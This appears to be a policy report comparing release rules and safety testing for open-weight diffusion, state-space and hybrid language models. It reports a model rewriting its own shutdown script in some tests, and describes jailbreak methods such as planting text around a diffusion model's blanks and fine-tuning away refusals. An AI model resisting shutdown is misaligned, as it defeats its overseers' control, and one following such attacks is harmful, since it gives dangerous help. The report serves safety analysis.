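# Pre-release safety evaluation for open-weight models with new architectures

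## Open weights, model architectures and how safety is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text by calculating with a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, which is then called an open-weight model. Before releasing a model, careful developers of both kinds check whether it could help someone do serious harm.

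Researchers designed most of those checks for models that write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but some newer models work differently. On 10 June 2026, Google published the weights of DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that drafts 256 tokens together and then revises the whole draft over several passes. Suppose a second developer is ready to publish a similar model. It has tests written for older designs, a limited budget, and no way to recall the weights once they are published. Which tests should it run first, and should a regulator require it to run any that fit the new design?

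The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider form of the same dispute, over whether some open-weight models should face special requirements, such as more rigorous testing before release, or receive special exemptions. It makes no policy recommendation.

### What publishing the weights allows

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without asking permission, keep private data off outside servers, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Bengio and colleagues mention legal drafting, medical notes and under-resourced minority languages as uses. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that the developer missed. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers withhold the training code and data. Some developers also attach licence restrictions, as Meta does with its Llama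 models.

The same freedom weakens safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are separate from the model. A service-side filter, for instance, is a program on the provider's servers that screens requests and answers, and it is not included in the download. Developers train refusals into the weights, so these are included, but anyone who has the weights can train them out again. This is usually called malicious fine-tuning, a term that also covers further training meant to raise a model's harmful skills. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard withstands such deliberate changes. Bengio and colleagues identify a key gap in the evidence on how well technical measures against misuse of open-weight models work in the real world.

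A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which will stop many casual users, but copies remain on private disks and other sites, and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. Google's page for DiffusionGemma on Hugging Face shows 1,952,156 downloads in a single month. Many of those are surely repeat or automated downloads, but there would still be too many copies to recall.

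How much this matters depends on what open-weight models can do, and they are close behind the best closed models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its combined index of capability. Many analysts therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. This approach can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over many releases, each adding only a little.

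### Four ways to produce one sentence

A model's architecture is the design of the computation that turns its input into its output, as distinct from its size or training data. Architectures are easiest to compare on one example, in which a traveller pastes a long ferry timetable into a model and asks when the next boat leaves. The right answer is "The ferry leaves at noon," with each word counted as one token.

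An autoregressive transformer writes the answer from left to right. It first computes a probability for every token that could come first, and a procedure called the sampler picks one, here "The". The model then runs again with "The" added to its input and produces "ferry", and so on, so five words take five runs. Tokens already written do not change. The probability of the whole answer is a product of five factors, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x₅ | x₁, …, x₄), each also conditioned on the timetable and the question. Attention is what makes the model a transformer. *The novelty exposed* (2026) explains that attention lets a model draw on information from other positions when it processes a word. When the model writes "noon", it can draw on the right row of the timetable. To make this possible, the model stores an entry for every token it has read or written.

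A diffusion language model works on every position in its answer at once. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two main variants. In masked diffusion, a five-word answer such as "The ferry leaves at noon" starts as five blanks. The first pass might produce "The ___ ___ at ___", the second "The ferry ___ at noon", and the third the full sentence. In uniform-state diffusion, the answer starts as five random words, and each pass replaces some of them with better ones. The model chooses each word without reference to the others chosen in the same pass, so with too few passes it may produce "The ferry leave at noon". Later passes can correct this if the method allows revision, which the simplest form of masked diffusion does not.

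Here the sampler determines how many passes to run, which positions to finalize first and when to stop, as well as which words to produce. Anyone who downloads the weights can change all of this.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², stating the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which DiffusionGemma was made, first answered −1, then worked through the sum, got −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma also leaned towards −1 in its first draft, but it moved to −15 and settled on −25 after five passes, before the reader saw anything. One example picked by the developer is not evidence of better arithmetic, and DiffusionGemma scores lower than Gemma 4 on mathematics benchmarks, but the example does show that the model can revise the start of an answer after drafting the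 rest. A refusal is also text and could be revised in the same way, so a tester who looks for one in the opening words of an answer may be assuming that the model wrote those words first.

A diffusion model can also be a transformer. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that diffusion specifies how to train a network and sample from it, but not which architecture the network uses. DiffusionGemma uses a transformer and generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, finishing each block before starting the next. It can also generate one token at a time with only a minor loss of quality, so a developer could test the same download in either mode, or both.

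State-space models differ from autoregressive transformers in how they store earlier text. Both write "The ferry leaves at noon" in the same order, but a state-space model doesn't keep an entry for each token of the timetable it has read. It updates a fixed-size store at every token, so the whole timetable takes up the same space as a single line would. If the store no longer contains the noon sailing when the question arrives, the model can't retrieve it from an earlier entry.

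A hybrid model mixes the two kinds of layer (a layer is one stage of the calculation a model runs for each token). Most layers carry a compressed memory of the timetable, and a few attention layers can still look up the exact row before the model writes "noon". The proportions vary. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 69 fixed-memory layers and 24 attention layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The newsletter codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes the memory in those 69 layers as a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, which stays the same size however long the timetable is, instead of a store that grows with every token.

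### Why developers want the newer designs

Diffusion models are attractive because they are fast. An autoregressive model must run a thousand times to produce a thousand tokens, and when it serves one user, the processor spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. *DiffusionGemma*, Google's announcement (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), compares the older method to a typewriter and the new one to a printing press. DiffusionGemma needs about 12 passes on average for a block of 256 tokens, and the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a speed of roughly 1,500 tokens a second on one high-end NVIDIA chip. Its output is lower in quality, however, and Google reports a score of 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 88.3% for Gemma 4. The gain in total output also disappears once more than about 32 people share the chip, so the design mainly suits people running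 a model on their own machine, where no service-side filter applies.

Developers build hybrid models to process long inputs with less memory and computation. A transformer's store of past tokens grows with the input, and attention has to search all of it. IBM's Granite 4.0 uses nine layers of Mamba-2, a state-space design, for each block of attention. Trilogyai's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* reports that this cuts memory needs on long inputs by over 70%. NVIDIA reports that its hybrid Nemotron 3 Super, which accepts inputs of up to a million tokens, has more than five times the throughput of the previous version. These gains matter most for agents, programs that accumulate long records as they work through long tasks.

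Pure state-space models have been less widely used. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* traces interest in them to December 2023, when the original Mamba appeared and researchers began to ask whether a model needs full attention at all. Since then, the answer has mostly been that it needs some. Interconnects names Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron 3 Nano and Granite 4 among the open hybrids. The trend has continued, and the newest entry in the table below, from Raschka's running catalogue *LLM Architecture Gallery*, dates from 19 November 2026.

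| Kind | Open release | Parameters | Design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive transformer | gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | 20 and 120 billion | Token by token, with attention throughout | Bengio and colleagues |
| Diffusion | LLaDA | 8 to 100 billion | Starts from blanks, blocks of 32 tokens | Kuleshov and colleagues |
| Diffusion | DiffusionGemma (Google, June 2026) | 26 billion | Starts from random tokens, blocks of 256 | Kuleshov and colleagues |
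| Diffusion | Nemotron Diffusion (NVIDIA, 2026) | 3 to 35 billion | Starts from blanks, blocks of 16; can also write token by token | Kuleshov and colleagues |
| State-space | Mamba (December 2023) | Research scale | Fixed-size memory only | Interconnects |
| Hybrid | Granite 4.0 (IBM, October 2025) | Several sizes | Mamba-2 and attention, 9 to 1 | trilogyai |
| Hybrid | Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra (NVIDIA, from December 2025) | Super: 120 billion | Mamba and attention | NVIDIA |
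| Hybrid | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | K3: 2.8 trillion | 69 fixed-memory and 24 attention layers | Raschka |
| Hybrid | Olala v1.0 Mini (November 2026) | 6.8 billion | 29 Mamba-3 and 7 attention layers | Raschka |

Of the two new families, diffusion models are still mid-sized, while hybrids now rank among the leading open-weight models. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with the parameters, data and computing power of a leading autoregressive model. Raschka's earlier survey, *Beyond Standard LLMs*, reported that the largest and most capable open-weight models were all autoregressive transformers. By July 2026 the largest was Kimi K3, a hybrid, which its developers say trails the two strongest closed models of the time (Kimi, 2026). A rule for "new architectures" would thus cover some of the most capable open models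 as well as small experiments.

### What a safety test measures

There are two kinds of safety tests. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw or guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Safeguard tests measure which requests the model complies with, and how easily someone can persuade it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Most safeguard tests use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave by disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or presenting it as part of a story.

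Safeguard tests and capability evaluations can give completely different results. A model may refuse every question about nerve agents and yet know a great deal about them, so it passes the safeguard test but still has a dangerous capability. Another may answer every such question confidently but wrongly, so it fails the safeguard test despite lacking the knowledge. Refusals matter a great deal in a closed model because the provider can defend and repair them, but in an open-weight model they last only until someone trains them away. For this reason, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss before releasing it and evaluated those versions too. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

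Safeguard tests usually measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which the safeguards fail. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful requests, and a judge (a person or another model) finds that 30 of the answers contain real help. The attack success rate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. With only 200 requests, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. If the tester then puts each request inside a fictional story and 90 succeed, the rate for that attack is 45%. Each rate applies only to the requests, attack and judge used in that test, so a model has no single attack success rate.

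The result also depends on the number of attempts. If a request gets through 5% of the time on a single attempt, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. Someone running a downloaded model can try as often as they like, paying only for electricity.

For a diffusion model, this list also includes the sampler settings. Google recommends a maximum of 48 passes per block for DiffusionGemma, but a user can choose 4, or stop halfway and edit the draft by hand. An attack success rate measured at the recommended settings may not hold at others, and only further testing can show whether it does. Architecture-specific testing means red-teaming and measurement that account for such design features.

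People disagree about what testing should be required before a developer publishes a model's weights. Some would require a model with a new architecture to pass tests designed for that architecture, because attacks and measurements made for older models may miss how a new design fails. Others would have the developer remove the safeguards from any model, whatever its architecture, and measure what it can then do, because attackers will remove them anyway. Opponents of any special requirement argue that a new architecture adds little risk by itself, and that a compulsory test would burden open research more than it would protect the public.

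## What release rules and company policies require today

A developer about to publish a 26-billion-parameter diffusion model would have several documents to read: the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's law on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), and two Chinese texts, DeepSeek's release policy and a framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI. None of them would require a test designed for diffusion models. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework comes closest because it calls for new tests when a model's architecture changes, but it is voluntary and covers only models near the frontier. The EU rules have legal force and mention architecture several times, mostly as something for the developer to describe.

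### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Offering the weights for download counts as placing the model on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act sets two levels of duty, and a model's level depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

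The lower level starts at roughly 10²³ operations for a model that generates text. Its provider must document the model, including its architecture, for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties includes a safety test. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and make no money from access. A licence that charges commercial users fails that last condition, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

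The EU AI Act requires safety testing for its higher tier of models, those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model lacks such capabilities, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. Open-source models in this tier are not exempt.

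Neither level depends on the number of parameters, but parameters allow a rough estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of training tokens. For a model that uses all 26 billion parameters, the higher level begins at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 64 trillion. That would be an exceptional amount of text for a model of this size. The lower level begins at a hundredth of that amount, which almost any serious developer would exceed. A 26-billion-parameter model therefore probably carries duties of documentation and none of safety testing, unless the Commission designates it. The far larger Kimi K3 is a likelier candidate for the higher level, though its size alone does not settle the matter.

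The *AI Act Documents* include a statement from the safety chapter's drafters that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the Code's higher level.

A developer can convert a model, changing how it produces every answer, without creating a new model under the Commission's guidelines. Google made DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, and another company could convert someone else's autoregressive model in the same way. That company would become the provider of a new model only if the conversion used more than a third of the original's training compute, and even then it would only have to document the change. If the original developer does the conversion, the result belongs to the same model's lifecycle and is never a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

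### What the Code of Practice requires before release

The EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial tests, and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following it. Other companies must show by other means that they meet the same legal duties.

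The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Mistral, IBM and Microsoft as signatories. Meta declined to sign, and NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI are not listed. Most of the companies behind the best-known open-weight models therefore have not signed the Code, but the EU AI Act still applies to them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before placing a systemic-risk model on the market. The signatory first identifies the risks, which must include large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decides whether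 the risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If it is not, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may release the model only once it judges the risk acceptable.

Several of the Code's requirements suit open-weight models. Testers must draw out as much capability as a realistic attacker could, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to do it. They must also check whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), to the extent that the release decision depends on those safeguards. The evaluation team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A signatory that follows these provisions already does much of what advocates of testing without safeguards want, whatever the model's architecture.

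Other provisions of the Code fit open weights poorly. If the risk turns out to be unacceptable, one of the responses it lists is to recall the model, which nobody can do once the weights are published. Another option in the Code does work for open weights, which is to withhold them at first and widen access in stages.

Timing is also a problem. A signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's risks by the time of release. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days after release. Thousands of people may therefore have copies of an open-weight model before the office receives the complete test results.

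### Where architecture matters in the Code

Besides the full assessment, signatories must run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" during a model's life. Measure 1.2 gives examples of what can define a trigger point: time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computing power used to run the model, and its affordances (roughly, the tools and permissions available to it). Architecture is not among these examples, so a company could add it but isn't required to.

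For a completely new model the omission makes little difference, since the full assessment is due before release anyway. It matters more for a company that converts or rebuilds a model it has already assessed, because the Code lets the company reuse whichever parts of its earlier assessment it judges "still appropriate".

The Code's other provisions on architecture concern documentation. A company's report to the AI Office must describe the model's architecture at a high level and explain how it differs from the company's other models. The company must also make a detailed description available on request. Measure 7.5 requires information about material changes in the overall risk landscape, and one of its examples is a summary of any novel architecture that greatly improves efficiency or capability. A diffusion model much faster than its rivals might qualify. The interim report must include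 this information too, so the AI Office would learn of such a design by the time of release, even when the full test results come later.

Measure 3.2 is a stronger basis for architecture-specific testing. It requires evaluation methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", along with open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. A regulator could reasonably argue that a jailbreak test written for left-to-right generation is not appropriate for a model that revises a whole block at once. The Code's introduction supports this reading by extending risk assessment to the software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs. For a diffusion model, that would naturally include the sampler. But none of this is explicit in the Code, and a developer could reply that a harmful answer is equally harmful however the model produced it.

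Architecture has its most direct effect in an exemption. Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, but they can skip this for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either predate the Code or have passed a full assessment, and the company needs to know its architecture and other characteristics well. Samwald and colleagues then set three conditions for the new model:

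- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- On light-weight, state-of-the-art benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from negligible differences.
- The company knows of no difference, in architecture or anything else, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

Suppose a company has fully assessed an autoregressive model above the systemic-risk threshold and then converts it into a diffusion model. The diffusion version will probably score lower, as DiffusionGemma does against Gemma 4 in mathematics, so it easily meets the benchmark condition. Whether outsiders test it then depends on what effects the company expects from the conversion. A company that has never studied how diffusion affects refusals may sincerely know of no reason for concern.

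The Code limits this loophole by requiring the company to leave a wide safety margin for what it does not know and to justify its use of the exemption to the AI Office. Still, a similar architecture helps a model qualify, while a difference counts against it only when someone can foresee the harm. A company that has done little research on its new design may therefore find the exemption easier to claim than one that has looked for problems and found some.

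A signatory can also go without outside evaluators if it searches for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. It must then take the missing evaluation into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A failed search seems more likely with an unusual architecture, because fewer people have experience testing it.

After release, a signatory must update its report if new findings undermine the tests it relied on. A newly discovered attack on diffusion models could undermine those tests, though updating the report would help only with later releases.

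### How the EU enforces these rules

The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers notify the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, but they do not need its approval to release the model.

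Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. DiffusionGemma and Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, so they do not get this grace period.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In both inquiries, the regulator is examining what companies tell it rather than testing each release itself.

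That second role is unlikely for now because the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size could investigate a few models closely but could hardly develop new tests for every architecture as well, so in practice the developer still chooses the test. Penalties are also of limited use once weights are public, although a fine may make the company more careful next time.

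### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these documents that explicitly makes a change of architecture a reason for new tests. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open-weight models. Its recommendations for developers are not binding.

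The key passage lists five kinds of material change: changes to the training data, the methods used in post-training (the stage where developers usually teach a model to refuse), the architecture, the model's ability to use tools and act as an agent, and how the developer releases it. After any of these, the developer should re-test the affected components instead of relying on earlier assessments. Under this rule, a company that replaced most of a model's attention layers with state-space layers could not simply carry over its old results.

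The passage doesn't define a material change or specify which tests should follow. It might not cover converting a transformer to diffusion, since a diffusion model can still be a transformer and the developer could claim that the architecture hadn't changed. The conversion might still count as a change in post-training methods, depending on interpretation.

The rest of the framework is mostly about what an attacker could do with the weights, whatever the architecture. Tse and colleagues want developers to simulate tampering before release and to treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary. They also want developers to judge a model by the capability a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and to set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model. The tampering methods they list include fine-tuning, editing the weights, compressing the model and merging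 it with others, but not changing the sampler, which anyone with a diffusion model can do without touching the weights.

After these tests, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified maliciously. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and some monitoring of their effects.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might release the model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, or give access only to vetted researchers.
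- **Red:** the model crosses a "red line", a limit on unacceptable outcomes such as serious help with a biological attack. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

The zones have no numerical boundaries. Developers are to weigh together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. This flexibility makes sense when evidence is limited, but it means two careful companies could put the same model in different zones.

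The framework covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in dangerous areas approach or match those of frontier models. For releases well below that level, it recommends simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry. An experimental diffusion model with 26 billion parameters would most likely fall into this lower group. The re-testing rule therefore applies mainly to large hybrids such as Kimi K3, and hardly at all to the mid-sized models on which developers first try new designs.

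### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy binds only DeepSeek, which enforces it itself. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy requires separate approvals for the hosted service and the weights, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website does not automatically qualify for download.

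The company compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and uses the results to place the model in one of three tiers for each area. A model with modest overall scores can therefore still face strict treatment in one area.

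| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, safeguards, tests without service-side filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
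| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Analysis that documents a safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

This procedure assesses marginal risk, so a model's rating depends on which other models are already available. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model in January, a DeepSeek model that would have been rated L2 in December may be rated L1 without any change to the model. DeepSeek's assessors must also record a model's cumulative contribution to risk, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

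Every model that DeepSeek plans to publish must undergo tests in all four areas without service-side filters (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). In a recent evaluation, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. These figures concern one behaviour of one model, but anyone relying on the filtered result would have badly underestimated how often the downloaded model attempts this.

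But removing the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, so the test doesn't show what the model would do after malicious fine-tuning. Neither 程 nor ChinaTechNews mentions any requirement to test fine-tuned versions. OpenAI went further by adversarially fine-tuning gpt-oss before release.

Architecture plays a minor role in DeepSeek's policy. The document published with each model must state the model's architecture, size and known limitations, and the reasons for the release decision. 程 reports no rule requiring new tests for a new architecture. A DeepSeek diffusion model that scored below the best open-weight model in all four areas would be classified as L1. That classification could be wrong if the tests did not suit the model's design and underestimated its capabilities.

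The decision relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis for L3 models. The policy keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases, but the ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from across the company, including its product and model teams. Some of the people who approve a release may therefore also want it to happen.

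### California's law and other developers' frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. As enacted, it covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb used above, a 26-billion-parameter model would need about 640 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, so the law does not cover mid-sized diffusion models.

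Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law makes no exception for open-weight models. It does not prescribe particular tests, and a new architecture does not in itself trigger the requirements, although a developer that rebuilt an existing frontier model with a new architecture would probably have "substantially modified" it.

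Companies covered by both California and EU rules can use one framework document to meet much of what each requires. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for such a document, drawing on both California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks by 2025. The frameworks from Google, Meta and OpenAI call for stricter measures mainly when a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A new architecture could therefore lead to stricter measures if it made a model more capable, but might not if it only made the model's refusals easier to bypass, because the model's capabilities would be the same.

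Google and OpenAI have also signed the EU Code, so any of their models with systemic risk must go through the Code's full assessment. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work corresponds to the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Meta and NVIDIA have not signed it and would have to satisfy the Act in some other way if they offered such a model in the EU. Companies can probably still choose which safety tests to run on smaller models, including the diffusion models that Google and NVIDIA have published so far.

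| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Test before the weights are public | Mention of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower level | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | About 10²³ training operations | None | Documentation only |
| EU AI Act, higher level, with the Code of Practice | Providers of systemic-risk models; the Code itself binds only signatories | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Full risk assessment, including fine-tuning attacks where relevant; outside evaluation with exceptions | Documentation; similarity to a safe model can help a model avoid outside evaluation |
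| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Nobody; voluntary | Capabilities near the frontier; material changes call for re-testing | Worst-case tests with simulated tampering | A material change calls for re-testing, with no test specified |
| DeepSeek policy | DeepSeek | Every release, with stricter steps from L2 upwards | Tests in four risk areas without service-side filters | Stated in the model's documentation |
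| California's SB 53, as enacted | Developers of frontier models | More than 10²⁶ training operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | No particular test; large developers must follow and report on their own framework | None |

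## The case for testing each new architecture on its own terms

No current rule or policy requires developers to test a diffusion model with tests designed for diffusion models. The argument for doing so is that a model learns to refuse harmful requests while producing text in a particular way, so changing how it produces text may change when it refuses. The new process also creates ways to attack the model that older tests do not cover, so a model can pass those tests and still be easy to misuse. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to look for these weaknesses before release.

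### Why refusals may depend on how a model writes

Most work on refusals has concerned autoregressive models. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) describes this work as a contest over the first few words of the answer. Attackers try to make the model begin with something like "Sure, here is", and defenders try to make it begin with "I cannot". According to *TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), most methods for teaching refusals rely on the model writing from left to right.

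A diffusion model need not generate its answer from beginning to end, so Xie and colleagues question whether an analysis centred on the first words still applies. In their experiments with LLaDA, the middle of the answer mattered more for safety than the opening.

DiffusionGemma is a good test of this worry because it started with whatever refusals Gemma 4 had learned. The retraining for diffusion used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's training. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists helpfulness, mathematics, coding and instruction-following among the training goals. It does not list refusals, but Google adapted Gemma 4's training data, which may well include examples of them.

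Further training may have left the refusals intact, or it may have weakened them unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training examples weakened refusals. A model's performance can also depend heavily on how it generates text. The same DiffusionGemma weights score 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics exam, when generating by diffusion and 84.2% when generating one token at a time. A refusal rate can't be inferred from a mathematics score, but a 15-point gap is a good reason not to assume that refusals measured in one mode will hold in the other.

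This reasoning gives less support to special tests for hybrids, which still generate text from left to right. Testing them separately needs a different justification, such as the information that their compressed memory might lose.

### Openings that older tests miss

Suppose someone runs a diffusion model at home and asks it for harmful instructions. Before generation starts, they type a sentence at the end of the blank answer saying that the instructions above are complete. The model then has to fill the gap before that sentence, and the harmful instructions fit best there. An autoregressive model generates each word using only the words before it, so people who designed tests for such models had no reason to include this attack.

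Mo and colleagues tested four diffusion models with and without planted text around the blanks the models fill in. When the models received only a harmful request, at most 3% of their answers were harmful. With planted text both before and after the blanks, between 58% and 93% were harmful, depending on the model, the set of requests and the length of the text. A developer who had tested only plain requests would have reported an excellent result that was accurate only for people who use the model as the developer expects.

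*Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2026) reports a related weakness. If a word of agreement appears in the draft partway through generation, later passes can move the draft towards a harmful answer, even in a model trained to refuse.

DiffusionGemma may not share these weaknesses. The models Mo and colleagues tested start from blanks, whereas DiffusionGemma can overwrite any word in an unfinished block, so it might erase the planted sentence. But the user could put the sentence back after every pass, so only a test on DiffusionGemma would show whether the attack works.

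Someone with the weights could also train the refusals away, but planting a sentence is much easier. It takes no training data or extra computing power, so far more people could do it.

The new design can also help defenders. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker who can only send prompts struggles to control the middle of an answer, and they trained LLaDA to place refusals there. This could be an advantage for a hosted service, but it offers less protection once people can download the weights, because they can write into the middle of the answer directly.

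### Why the tests would have to come before release

Being unable to recall released weights matters most when someone finds a repair. Yamabe and Sakuma trained models to recover from drafts that already contained words of agreement, which greatly reduced the weakness with little loss of performance. A company that hosts its model could apply such a repair for every user at once, but after an open release, an attacker can keep the old version.

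A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let q be the chance that a diffusion-specific test finds a serious flaw that older tests missed, H the harm that fixing the flaw would prevent, and D the cost of the test and the delay. Testing first is worthwhile if

q × H > D.

For a hosted model, H includes only the harm done before the provider finds and fixes the flaw. For an open-weight model, H also includes all the harm people do with the flawed version after that, so it could be much larger.

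H is also the argument's weakest point, because fixing a flaw prevents little harm if the model's marginal risk is low. DiffusionGemma is a weak example in this respect, because anyone can download Gemma 4, which is more capable. The argument would be much stronger for a diffusion model that outperformed every other open-weight model.

The researchers who supply the evidence ask for less than a legal requirement. Yamabe and Sakuma call for safety research specific to diffusion models. Xie and colleagues note that little such research exists and propose a training method. Mo and colleagues offer a benchmark because almost all existing ones were designed for autoregressive models. Concordia AI and Z.AI's clause on re-testing after a change of architecture comes closer to a release rule, but it is voluntary.

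*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a red-teaming study of Google's open models, also recommends a comprehensive safety re-evaluation after architectural changes, but its evidence for this is thin. Gemma 3, the first generation to accept images, appeared less safe than the one before, but with only three runs per model, the study could not establish a statistically significant difference between any two generations. A change in the training data could also explain the result.

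None of these groups calls for a binding rule. Anyone who wants one still has to show that requiring the tests would do more good than recommending them, and that the tests are mature enough to write into law.

### What Google published about DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma was Google's first open diffusion model for text, according to a team member quoted by gihyo.jp (2026). Google therefore had no earlier release of the same kind to compare it with.

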